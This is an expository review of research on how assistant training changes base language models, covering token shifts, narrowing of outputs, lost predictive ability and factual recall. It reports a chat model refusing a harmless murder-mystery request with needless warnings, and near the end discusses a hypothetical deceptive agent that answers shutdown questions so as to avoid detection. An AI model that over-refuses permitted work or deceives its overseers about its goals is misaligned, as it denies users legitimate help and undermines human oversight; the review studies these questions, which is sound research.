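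Even at the positions with a large divergence, training mostly reordered tokens that already ranked high in the base model. At about 30% of these positions, the trained model's top token was also the base model's top token, with a different probability. The trained model's top token was among the base model's top three at over 80% of these positions for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. It had a probability below 1% in the base model at only about 5% of the positions for DAPO and almost none for SimpleRL.

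Meng and colleagues then swapped tokens between the two models to test whether these few positions mattered. One model wrote the solution, but the other supplied the next token wherever their distributions differed by more than a set amount. The table gives the results for AIME 2024, counting only swaps that changed the token.

| Model writing the solution | Source of swapped tokens | Swaps per solution | Share of tokens | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
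|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Swapping a few dozen tokens was thus enough for the base model to match SimpleRL's accuracy, or for SimpleRL to lose it. On the 2025 problems, 13 swaps per solution raised the base model's accuracy from 5% to over 14%, slightly above SimpleRL's 12.7%. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps increased, so the gain didn't depend on a single token.

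The base model could evidently produce most of a correct solution once something else had made the critical choices. This doesn't mean that it could have solved the problems alone with a little luck, because the procedure used the trained model at every position to find out where to step in, and knowing where to step in is much of the skill.

When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on example answers (SFT), many more positions diverged than after reinforcement learning, and they were spread over the whole response. *The Imitation Game* (2026) reports the same contrast using the ranking method. After SFT on reasoning data, 78.9% of positions were unshifted and 5.5% were shifted, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, changed the base model's probabilities much less. Many of the tokens that SFT shifted involved formatting and description rather than reasoning.

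### Which training stage made the change?

Llama-2-7b-chat has 3 percentage points more shifted positions than Vicuna, which started from the same base model and had no RLHF. The difference could come from RLHF, but it could also come entirely from SFT, where the two models learned from different example answers. Settling this would require comparing Llama-2-7b-chat with its own SFT checkpoint, saved just before reinforcement learning.

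A blog post originally titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF" mistakenly attributed to RLHF the way text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, concentrated its probability on oddly few outputs. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* later corrected this, explaining that OpenAI had trained the model on the same human feedback data but with a method other than RLHF. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a post from the company Conjecture, then reported that the original results did not reproduce in text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. In some cases, the RLHF models' probabilities were even less concentrated than those of base models.

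Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, also argues that RLHF is blamed too much for the loss of variety in models' writing. The study covers 13 existing models and four trained for it. For each of 24 features of style, such as bullet points, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", Mahapatra divides the feature's frequency in a model's output by its frequency in human-written text. The existing models used numbered lists about 19 times as often as the human texts on average, and semicolons only 3% as often. Four pairs of base and instruct models showed no statistically significant difference in the average ratio, and Mahapatra concludes that neither instruction tuning nor RLHF makes the loss of variety worse.

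| Base and instruct pair | Average ratio, base | Average ratio, instruct | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

The numbers don't support such a firm conclusion. The average rose substantially in three of the four pairs. With only 24 features, which vary enormously, a test can easily miss a real effect, so a high p-value is weak evidence that there is none. The pairs also compare base models with finished instruct models, so they can't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference training. The Mistral pair also compares different versions, with a version 0.3 base model and a version 0.2 instruct model.

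The largest increase, the OLMo instruct model's, is doubtful. Most of that model's average comes from Markdown headers, which it used about 2,100 times as often as its human baseline, a sample of the Dolma corpus that contains almost no headers. The same output would have headers at about 2.6 times the human rate if it were compared with the Pile, the baseline for most of the other models.

Mahapatra rightly points out that human baselines cover all kinds of writing, while the study's 15 prompts all ask for expository essays, which contain more lists and headings whether a person or a model writes them. A model can therefore use a feature more often than the human baseline without any change in its next-token probabilities. The highest rate of "delve into" came from a base model, Llama-3.1-8B.

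Better evidence comes from developers who publish a checkpoint after every stage. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) generated 16 answers to each prompt from the checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. In the version that learned to reason at length before answering, SFT removed 62% of the base model's variety, DPO removed another 4%, and RLVR restored 4%. In the version that answers directly, SFT removed 38%, DPO 23% and RLVR 5%. When the developers applied RLVR straight to the base model, 93% of the variety remained.

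The same method can therefore remove much or little variety, depending on the data and on how much variety earlier stages have left. The reasoning version's SFT examples came from only two teacher models, which Karouzos and colleagues think explains the early loss. However, the direct-answer version's SFT started from the reasoning version's SFT checkpoint, so its 38% includes variety that was lost and then partly regained. The study also measures whole answers instead of next-token probabilities, and Olmo 3 went through DPO and RLVR, not RLHF with a separate reward model. Mahapatra acknowledges that earlier researchers who compared SFT with RLHF directly found less variety after RLHF.

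*Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that, in a controlled series of models, SFT and reward-based training affected the variety of next-token predictions differently from the variety of finished outputs. This is another reason not to treat token probabilities and whole answers as interchangeable.

*DPO-Shift* (2025) compares an SFT model with the same model after DPO. On test data, both the answers people chose and the ones they rejected became much less probable. This is possible because DPO trains on the difference between the two answers' log-ratios, which can grow while both probabilities fall. If the chosen answer falls from 10% to 5% and the rejected one from 10% to 1%, the chosen answer becomes five times as probable as the rejected one, and with β = 1 the implied chance that people prefer it rises from 50% to 83%. The 14 percentage points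 that the two answers lost go to answers outside the compared pair.

### Few changed tokens, large changes in the answer

Lin and colleagues took their results as strong support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. *LIMA* (2023) introduced the term for the claim that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use when responding to users. *LIMA*'s evidence was that SFT on just 1,000 examples could produce a good assistant.

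Lin and colleagues did no training, and instead gave base models a prompt with general instructions and three example answers in the style of an assistant. With this prompt, the base Llama-2-70b averaged 4.74 out of 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety, against 4.67 for the RLHF version. Language models did the scoring, but human judges also compared 100 pairs of answers. They called 75% of the pairs ties and preferred the prompted base model in 16.5%, twice as often as they preferred the RLHF model. For the smaller Llama-2-7b, the RLHF version scored higher, at 4.47 against 4.33 for the prompted base model.

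This is good evidence that a base model already has much of what an assistant needs for everyday questions. The small number of shifted tokens is much weaker evidence, because answers can differ greatly even when few tokens shift. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked for a creative twist for a murder mystery. Llama-2-70b-chat began its reply with "I cannot", warned about the harm that murder mysteries may cause, and suggested a scavenger hunt instead. The prompted base model offered ten plot twists.

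Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model starts its answer to this request with "Here" 70% of the time, "Sure" 20%, "One" 9% and "Sorry" 1%, and that it refuses if and only if it starts with "Sorry". Training then raises "Sorry" to 90%, scales down the other three, and leaves every later probability alone. In a refusal of 100 tokens, the first token is shifted because the base model ranked it fourth. If the base model would also have picked each of the other 99, given the words before them, 99% of positions are unshifted, even though the refusal rate has risen from 1% to 90%. The KL divergence between the two models' answers is 3.8, all of it from the first token, and averaging it over 100 positions would make the change look small, at 0.04.

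*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) calls a token like "Sorry" a forking token because replacing it with another leads to a very different outcome. *Nudging* (2024) uses such points to steer a base model without training it. The base model generates text until the probability of its top token falls below a threshold, then a small tuned model supplies the next word, and the base model continues. This works because the base model's uncertainty predicts where its choices will differ from a tuned model's. In the RLVR results, however, DAPO also changed some tokens to which the base model gave a high probability.

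It is also hard to tell whether a token matters just by looking at it. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) describes a base model that tended to answer directly and was sometimes wrong. Changing a few stylistic tokens, such as an opening "To find", made it work step by step and get the answer right more consistently. The swapping experiments in *Sparse but Critical* also support this. Most of the base model's tokens that ruined a solution looked reasonable, and a human reader would often have considered them equivalent to the ones they replaced.

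The hypothesis also explains improvements in reasoning less well than changes in style and format. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), about 100 examples were enough to fix most errors of style and format, while reasoning kept improving as the researchers added more. After 100 examples, the answers could look competent to a casual reader but were still wrong. The paper concludes that pretraining doesn't supply all of a model's abilities. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the extra examples only taught the model to apply what it had learned in pretraining, and the paper doesn't rule this out.

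Much of this dispute is about what "knowledge" and "capabilities" mean. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) objects that nobody had defined these terms precisely enough to test the claim, and proposes measuring the length of the shortest program that gets a given performance out of a model. In tests on SmolLM3 and Olmo 3, the later training stages greatly shortened the program needed to reach the same strong performance. A base model can thus have an ability that is hard to use, and making it easy to use is a real change for anyone who simply types a question.

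## Why do answers become more alike, and can the model still predict ordinary text?

Assistant training leaves a language model with far fewer plausible ways to start an answer and somewhat fewer ways to continue it, so its answers to the same question are more alike. The chat models researchers have tested also predict ordinary text less well than their base models. It is less clear whether much of value is lost along with the variety, or whether the trained model is still best described as a predictor of text.

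### Counting the branches

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure the narrowing with the branching factor, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step. It depends on entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out:

$$H_t = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad B = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} H_t\right)$$

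Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ at position $t$, $N$ is the length of the answer, and the entropies are averages over many sampled answers. Four equally probable tokens at every step would give a branching factor of 4. The four unequal probabilities in the first toy table about Australia's capital give 2.6, and halving the temperature lowers this to 1.6.

Yang and colleagues compared base and chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on tasks that included answering multiple-choice questions, writing news and stories, avoiding banned words and continuing strings of random tokens. They drew 50 answers for each prompt, sampling each token only from the most probable tokens that together made up 90% of the probability.

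The base models' branching factor was usually two to five times that of the chat models. At the start of an answer, the gap could be as large as 12 for the base model and 1.2 for the chat model. If those values held for five tokens, the base model would have about 250,000 equally likely openings and the chat model two or three. Assistant training also affected the branching factor more than the model's size, its generation or the amount of information in the prompt did.

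A branching factor near 1 still leaves room for many wordings. At 1.2, a 100-token answer has the equivalent of about 80 million equally likely versions, so two answers will rarely match word for word. The branching factor also doesn't measure differences in meaning. A model that always splits its probability evenly between two synonyms has a branching factor of 2, although all its answers mean the same thing. If it instead puts 99% on one token and 1% on another that leads to a completely different answer, the branching factor at that step is only 1.06.

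These chat models differ from their base models by SFT as well as RLHF, so Yang and colleagues also measured checkpoints saved between the stages, using 11 story plots as prompts. In one public series of models, the branching factor fell from 4.05 to 2.35 with SFT, and then to about 2.17 with either DPO or PPO, the standard RLHF algorithm. In OLMo 2, SFT caused the larger drop in the 7-billion-parameter model (42.3%, against 20.5% for DPO), but DPO caused the larger drop in the 13-billion-parameter model (25.6%, against 14.9% for SFT). The PPO figure is the most direct evidence here about RLHF. It suggests that SFT narrowed the model's answers much more than RLHF did, but it comes from 11 plots and one training recipe, so we can't tell how general that is.

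The range of likely next tokens also narrows as an answer goes on, in both base and chat models. To find out why, the researchers replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of an answer with random ones. The branching factor jumped, then generally fell again as the model continued. The narrowing therefore seems to come from the model building on what it has already written. Assistant training makes the branching factor start lower and fall faster.

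Yang and colleagues suspect that a few typical opening words cause much of the narrowing in answers. They tested this with the nudging method described earlier, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct to supply words to the much larger base model Llama-3-70B. Most of these words came early, and the branching factor fell quickly on everyday requests and more slowly on multiple-choice questions. This supports the idea that the base model can already produce narrow, assistant-like continuations when given the right opening. But the instruct model supplied words exactly where the base model had the most options, so some drop was to be expected.

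Sampling settings matter less when there are fewer branches. When the researchers raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1 and removed the 90% cut-off, Llama-3-70B's accuracy on science and mathematics questions fell from 78.0% to 63.5%, while the instruct version fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. The benefit varies between models, as the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still lost a fifth of its accuracy.

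They also kept the first 25 or 200 tokens of a reasoning model's answers, sampled new endings, and found that accuracy dropped sharply. They take this as a sign that the model commits to one path. This result is harder to interpret, because a new ending drawn from the same model after the same beginning has the same distribution as the original ending. Average accuracy should therefore stay the same, unless the original answers were not a random sample or the sampling settings differed.

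### Predicting other people's text

In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) had already proposed that a model loses some of its ability to predict text when it learns to act as an assistant. They measured prediction with perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss per token. The formula is similar to the one for the branching factor, but perplexity is usually measured on text that someone else wrote. Suppose a document continues "The capital of Australia is" with "a", to which the toy model gave a probability of 8.7%. The perplexity of that token is 11.5. If training lowered its probability to 1%, the perplexity would rise to 100, even if the model had become surer of its own answer.

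The study compared the base models Llama 2 and OLMo with chat models built from them, on nine collections of text. These included Wikipedia, web pages, scientific papers, news published after the models were released, example instructions, and conversations with assistants. The chat models consistently had higher perplexity, even on the instructions and conversations. Li and colleagues call all the chat models RLHF models, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of RLHF from that of SFT.

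A rise in loss on web pages is expected, because pretraining minimises exactly this loss and changing the probabilities for another purpose will probably increase it. The results on conversations are more informative, because conversations resemble the situations that chat models are trained for. Even so, a chat model learns to write answers that people prefer, rather than to reproduce the mix of good and mediocre answers in a collection of conversations.

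Li and colleagues then trained both kinds of model further on text from the same sources, and the chat models still predicted it less well. They conclude only that the lost predictive ability isn't trivial to restore. Because both kinds had the extra training, the result doesn't show that the information is gone, and a longer run might have closed the gap.

Overconfidence can't explain the whole loss. In one test, models predicted the last word of a story passage, and the researchers counted the wrong guesses each model ranked above the right word. Changing the temperature wouldn't affect this count, because it depends only on the ranking. The count averaged 7.6 for the Llama 2 base model with 7 billion parameters and 10.0 for its chat version. For the pair with 70 billion parameters, it averaged 6.2 and 8.6. The larger chat model still got the word right almost as often as its base model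 (66.5% against 67.6%), so most of the damage was further down the ranking.

When continuing their own text, the chat models gave their top token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. But on text written by people, the chat models gave a non-negligible probability to slightly more tokens than the base models did. This suggests that the chat models' predictions are narrower mostly on text written the way they write.

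Li and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts, using a looser cut-off for the chat models than for the base models so that both kinds had similar variety in short word sequences. Even so, the most common ten-token phrase for each prompt appeared in 60% of a chat model's answers on average, and about a quarter of the answers shared a phrase of 25 tokens, roughly a sentence. These repeated phrases, which the paper calls anchor spans, tended to come in the same order, with more varied text in between. For example, nearly all the chat model's answers about the differences between Python and JavaScript followed one outline, while the base model's answers had no common outline.

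### Does acting require a predictable future?

Li and colleagues think the narrowing is useful because it makes the rest of an answer more predictable, so the model can choose an opening based on what will follow. For example, "There are three main differences" is a good opening only if three differences follow, so it is risky if the model would fail to list them half the time.

This matters more in long answers. If each token has a 1% chance of derailing the answer, only 13% of 200-token answers stay on track. At 0.1%, 82% do. Anchor spans may help by bringing the model back to text it can continue reliably. A model that predicts ordinary documents must instead spread its probabilities as widely as real writing varies. The paper concludes that a model of fixed capacity can't be both the best possible predictor and the best possible actor.

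This argument explains why a model's own answers should be predictable, but not why the model should get worse at predicting a Wikipedia article, because one network can give broad probabilities in one context and narrow ones in another. Li and colleagues' own measurements show something like this, with narrow distributions on the chat models' text and broad ones on human text. The claim that the trade-off is necessary therefore assumes limited capacity, and the paper doesn't measure how tight that limit is. A simpler explanation is that nothing in ordinary RLHF rewards predicting articles, so the skill decays. If so, mixing pretraining text into the training, as the InstructGPT team did, should preserve much of it.

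The paper also looks for signs of planning. A simple classifier used the internal activations of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to predict tokens up to three steps ahead, and it was more accurate for the chat version than for the base version. But the chat version's text is easier to predict anyway, as the researchers acknowledge, so this is weak evidence that the model plans ahead.

The perplexity tests used models from 2023 and early 2024. Yang and colleagues found concentrated probabilities in newer models too, including Qwen3-4B, whose instruct version had a branching factor of only about 1.1 to 1.4, but they didn't test how well these models predict human text. Some newer methods train models to act and predict together. Wolfe's *Agentic World Models* describes reinforcement learning that also trains the model to predict how its environment will respond to its actions. This suggests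 that acting and some kinds of prediction can support each other, but a model could predict its environment well and still predict news stories poorly.

### What disappears from the answers

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that much of the lost variety was never useful. Base models often write answers that are off topic or unhelpful, such as a block of computer data in reply to an ordinary question. A chat model leaves these out and often combines into one long answer what the base model spreads over several short ones.

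Lake and colleagues used 434 questions on disputed topics and 50 open-ended questions, such as how to improve one's time management. They drew five answers to each question from Llama-2-7b, from its chat version, and from Llama-2-7b with a prompt developed by Lin and colleagues, which contains instructions and example answers. Word overlap in the table is the share of distinct word stems that two answers from the same model have in common, excluding very common words. GPT-4 rated helpfulness from 1 to 5.

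| Questions | Model | Word overlap | Length relative to base | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed topics | Base | 0.17 | 1 | 2.21 |
| Disputed topics | Base with prompt | 0.23 | 5.5 | 4.00 |
| Disputed topics | Chat | 0.36 | 11.1 | 4.78 |
| Open-ended | Base | 0.11 | 1 | 3.08 |
| Open-ended | Base with prompt | 0.24 | 1.8 | 4.34 |
| Open-ended | Chat | 0.34 | 3.7 | 4.94 |

Part of the extra overlap may come from length, because two long answers on the same topic have more chances to use the same words. But length can't be the whole explanation, because on the disputed topics GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were about a quarter as long as Llama 2 Chat's but had a higher overlap, at 0.45.

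GPT-4 also judged how much of each base answer the chat model's answer covered. On the open-ended questions, the base answers with a lot of uncovered content tended to be unhelpful, while the chat model's answer covered most of what was in the helpful ones. On the disputed topics, the base model usually answered either yes or no, while the chat model usually presented both sides and did so consistently. In the paper's terms, the chat model has less distributional pluralism (a range of views across answers) and more Overton pluralism (a range of views within one answer).

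Suppose the base model says yes in 60% of its answers and no in 40%, while the chat model always gives both sides. A reader who asks once may well be better off with the chat model. But someone who samples repeatedly to estimate probabilities can no longer recover the 60 to 40 ratio, which gave some evidence of how people write on the topic. A measure of whether the chat answer covers the same points doesn't detect this loss.

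Lake and colleagues then tried to make the base model imitate the chat model using only prompts. On the open-ended questions, the closest of five base-model answers produced with the best prompts had a word overlap of 0.33 with the chat model's answer. Two chat-model answers had an average overlap of 0.34 with each other. On the disputed topics, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36. Mistral's base and instruct models gave similar results.

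This shows that a base model can write much the same answer as a chat model, but not that it would choose the same content unaided. The best prompts included a summary of the answer it was supposed to imitate, and using only the closest of five answers also makes the two models look more alike. Without a summary, prompts that used the chat model's answers to other questions still brought the base model closer, but not as close.

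The study provides little evidence about larger models or other kinds of writing. Its models had about 7 billion parameters, its questions were all in English, and a language model did most of the judging. The temperature of 0.5 would also have suppressed many rare answers before anyone could check whether they were useful. The questions also allowed several answers to be combined into one, as when a single answer about time management contains five tips. Combining answers this way wouldn't help a writer who wants five different stories.

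### A conditioned predictor or an agent?

If a document begins "Expert readers gave the following answer their highest rating", a base model that predicts text well would give more probability to clear, relevant and well-organised continuations. Its branching factor would probably fall without any further training. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) consider whether RLHF has the same effect permanently. Under their RLHF conditioning hypothesis, the trained model still predicts text, but as though some condition held, for instance that a highly rated answer follows.

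The hypothesis builds on the Bayesian reading of RLHF by Korbak and colleagues. If each answer's reward is β times the logarithm of the probability that raters approve of it, the optimum is exactly the reference model's distribution conditioned on the raters' approval. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest asking people to estimate the probability that an answer has the desired property, and using the logarithm of that estimate as the reward. Even then, it may be unclear which condition the model has learned. A reward for helpfulness fits both "this is a helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful".

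RLHF might instead produce an agent that chooses its outputs to obtain a high reward. Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. To predict human writing, a model needs some machinery for predicting people who pursue goals, and RLHF might lead the model to use that machinery to choose its own outputs. Or the condition might be so complicated to store in the model's parameters that training instead favours a simple goal and the ability to work out what earns reward. They consider the conditioning hypothesis plausible but uncertain, and expect that a KL penalty or mixing pretraining text into the training would help keep the model a predictor.

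*Predicting vs. Acting* uses "agent" more loosely, for any model adapted to interact with users towards particular goals. A model can be an agent in that sense, and predict web pages poorly, without choosing its words for their consequences. High perplexity on ordinary text is also compatible with the conditioning hypothesis, because a predictor that always predicts a highly rated answer will predict an average web page poorly.

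A sharper test would use text that meets the condition. Researchers could sample many answers from the base model and keep each with a probability that depends on its reward. If RLHF has produced the conditional distribution, the trained model must on average give the kept answers a higher probability than the base model does. Li and colleagues' conversations weren't filtered this way, so the higher perplexity on them doesn't refute the hypothesis. *DPO-Shift* found that even preferred answers became less probable, which is closer to a refutation, at least for DPO. But those answers may still have been mediocre, since each only had to beat one alternative.

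An exact conditional would also keep the base model's odds between equally rated answers. Mode collapse, which Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge, is therefore evidence against exact conditioning. But it is weak evidence that the model is an agent, because imperfect optimisation can also cause mode collapse. A model may fit neither description well.

The open problems that Hubinger and colleagues list include whether further training can recover the original predictions, and whether some prompt can always make the base model do what the RLHF model does. Li and colleagues failed to restore their chat models, which is some evidence against the hypothesis, while Lake and colleagues' success with prompts is some evidence for it. Neither result is strong evidence, because Li and colleagues' study establishes little about longer training and the prompts in Lake and colleagues' study gave the base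 model a lot of help.

Hubinger and colleagues propose looking for an agent more directly by asking the model what it would do if people wanted to shut it down, or whether it would give an unhelpful answer now in return for being much more helpful later. Answers that consistently favour a long-term goal would suggest an agent, but a predictor could give the same answers if it were predicting a goal-directed character. Comparing the model with people would help a little, because a model much more goal-directed than people is probably not just predicting a person. A deceptive agent could still give whatever answers avoided detection, so evidence that there is no such agent would have to come from the model's internal workings.

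## Does RLHF change the facts a model knows, or only the ones it shows?

As far as the evidence goes, RLHF mostly changes the facts a model shows, not the ones it knows. GPT-4's exam scores were almost the same before and after RLHF, while its answers to questions about popular misconceptions improved a lot. But some instruct models recall exact facts much less often than their base models do, and one kind of reinforcement learning makes models slightly more likely to accept falsehoods they made up.

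A model can "know" a fact in several senses. The fact is recoverable if some method can get it out of the model, such as a different prompt, a multiple-choice question or a classifier that reads the model's internal activations. It is probable if the model assigns high probability to wordings that state it, and displayed if the model states it when asked. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia gives "Sydney" a probability of 60% and "Canberra" 40%. At a temperature near zero, it displays the wrong capital, although the right one is fairly probable. A model trained to decline geography questions would display no capital, even if it gave "Canberra" a probability of 99% after "The capital of Australia is".

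### Exam scores before and after RLHF

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the GPT-4 base model with the model after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%.

Scores on individual exams changed much more. The score in AP Chemistry, a US high-school exam, rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, and the score in AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%. But the microeconomics exam had only 30 questions, so the fall was a difference of four answers. On the four longest exams, scores changed by 2 to 3 percentage points, falling on the medical exam and rising on three sommelier theory exams.

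This comparison is good evidence that RLHF erased little of what the exams test. It is weaker evidence about recall, because a multiple-choice question includes the right answer, so the model only has to recognise it. Many of the exams also test reasoning or reading more than facts. OpenAI didn't make the same comparison for free-response questions, where its method would probably have favoured the model that had learned to follow instructions.

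Scores did change on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but it improved greatly after RLHF. When asked whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, the RLHF model chose "yes" over the familiar saying that you can't. A good text predictor gives that saying a high probability whatever it has learned about dogs, so RLHF could improve the score without adding any facts. OpenAI did not check the RLHF data for TruthfulQA questions. The GPT-4 Technical Report also found that post-training made the model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy.

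### Recalling a fact without seeing the options

In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) tested recall by asking four pairs of base and instruct models for the areas of 100 places. They drew 8 to 12 answers for each wording of the question and counted the most frequent answer as correct if it was within 5% of the true figure. To rule out an effect of the chat format, they also gave the instruct models the same unfinished sentences as the base models, such as "The area of X is".

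| Model | Base | Instruct, chat | Instruct, unfinished sentence | Right answer in at least one sample, base | Right answer in at least one sample, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88% | 59% | 58% | 95% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72% | 37% | 32% | 84% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 64% | 64% | 82% | 77% |
| Mistral Nemo | 71% | 63% | 66% | 90% | 87% |

The base model did better in every pair, and changing the prompt recovered little or nothing. Khalil and Mourad conclude that the tuned Gemma 3 27B forgot facts it had learned. Their test can't establish that, because it examines only a handful of sampled answers. An answer with a probability of 20% appears at least once in 12 samples 93% of the time, but one with a probability of 1% does so only 11% of the time. Training that lowered the correct answer's probability from 20% to 1% would therefore look like forgetting, even if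 a multiple-choice question or a little further training could recover the fact.

The size of the loss also depends on the training recipe. Gemma 2 27B is as large as Gemma 3 27B but lost far less. Khalil and Mourad then tested a fuller system on six kinds of fact, drawing at least 64 answers per question and keeping those that recurred. Replacing the base weights with the instruct weights lowered the score, which ranges from 0 to 1, by 0.085 for both Gemma 3 models and by 0.016 for Mistral Nemo. The score for Gemma 2 27B did not change.

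Scores fell least on common facts. When each version of Gemma 3 27B had a prompting system designed for it, the base model scored 0.82 on areas and the instruct model scored 0.62, but the two scored almost the same on naming a country's neighbours (0.96 and 0.95). As in the earlier comparisons of finished instruct models, SFT may have caused some or all of the loss.

### When a wrong answer beats a probable right one

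A model can get a question wrong even when it gives the right answer a high total probability. Suppose the right answer has three accepted wordings with a probability of 0.20 each, and a wrong answer has a single wording at 0.30. The right answer has 0.60 in total, but a program that always picks the most probable wording will pick the wrong answer. Sampling at temperature 1 would produce the right answer twice as often as the wrong one. At a temperature of 0.25, which raises every probability to the fourth power before rescaling, the wrong answer would come up about 63% of the time. So sharpening a distribution can turn mostly right answers into mostly wrong ones without changing the rank of any wording.

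Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, a paper at the ICML conference, looked for errors of this kind. They put 3,000 short trivia questions to each of nine Qwen and Llama instruct models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, always taking the most probable token. For each question they added up the probabilities of every token that could begin an accepted wording of the right answer:

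$$P_{\text{mass}}(c) = \sum_{v \in S_c} P(v \mid q)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $c$ is the right answer, and $S_c$ is the set of those first tokens. An error counts as a commitment failure if this total is at least 0.2.

In the smallest instruct model of each family, 16% of errors, which the paper calls hallucinations, met this definition. The share rose with size, to 41% in the largest Qwen model and 47% in the largest Llama model. It also rose with size at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.4. The larger models made fewer errors overall, but the number of commitment failures still went up, from 401 to 780 in the Llama family.

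The largest models did not necessarily know the answer in nearly half of these cases. In about 80% of commitment failures, the model's first token matched the right answer but the rest was wrong. "Adam" begins both "Adam Smith" and "Adam Levine", so the model may have put probability on "Adam" as the start of the singer's name. The clearer cases, in which the model chose a wrong first token despite the probability on the right ones, made up only 2.9% to 10.2% of errors. Some of the errors may also have been right answers phrased differently, because an answer counted as wrong unless it contained a listed wording.

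Comparison with the paper's base models shows what instruction training contributes. The base models' rates of wrong first tokens in the table are calculated from counts that Yeom and colleagues report.

| Model | Accuracy | Commitment failures, share of errors | Wrong first token, share of errors | Average probability of that wrong token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B base | 34.3% | 42% | 6.0% | 0.31 |
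| Qwen2.5-72B instruct | 36.4% | 41% | 6.0% | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-70B base | 37.5% | 40% | 11.2% | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-70B instruct | 44.7% | 47% | 10.2% | 0.49 |

Commitment failures, in which a model gives a wrong answer even though the right one is probable, were about as common in the large base models as in the instruct models. But the wrong token's probability in these cases was much higher after instruction training.

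Splitting probability among several right wordings, as in the example with three options at 0.20, explains only some of these failures. The paper presents splitting as the main difference between errors and comparable right answers, but results in its appendix weaken this claim for larger instruct models. In Qwen3.5-9B Instruct, a single wording typically held about 98% of the right answer's probability even when the model's first token was wrong. The main difference was in the total probability of the right wordings, which averaged about 0.26 for errors and 0.79 for correct answers. In the largest instruct models, the wrong token was typically about one and a half times as probable as all the right wordings combined.

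The splitting of an answer's probability among its different wordings matters more in small models and base models. Merging each answer's wordings and then choosing the most probable answer corrected about 6% of the wrong first tokens in the two large base models, but only about 2% in the two large instruct models.

### Facts that almost never reach the output

Other facts have almost no probability in the output and are still recoverable. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure knowledge by pairing every right answer to a question with every plausible wrong one and counting how often a scoring method ranks the right answer higher:

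$$K = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\right]$$

Here Ω is the set of pairs of a right answer $a$ and a wrong answer $\tilde a$, and $S$ is the score. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, either for the answer itself or for "True" when the model is asked whether the answer is correct. An internal score comes from a truth probe, here a linear classifier trained on the model's activations for other questions. If the internal score gives a clearly higher $K$ than every external score, the model has hidden knowledge.

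One question asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, "Volvo" 1.2% and "Volvo Buses" nearly zero. Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The output probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three pairs, asking the model to check each answer did so in five, and the truth probe did so in all eight.

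Gekhman and colleagues tested three instruct models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They drew 1,000 answers to each question and added the right answer if it hadn't come up. The probe's internal score was higher than the best external score for every model and every kind of question, by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 7.2% of questions, none of the 1,000 answers was right and the dataset's wording of the right answer had a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked that wording above every wrong candidate.

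This hidden knowledge is hard to use. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest internal score raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the sampled answers.

The probe's training data excluded the facts in the test, so it can't have succeeded by learning those answers. But picking the right answer from a list is easier than producing it, and it's reasonable to hesitate to say that a model knows a fact if it can only pick out the answer. The study also doesn't show that RLHF hides facts, because it includes no base models.

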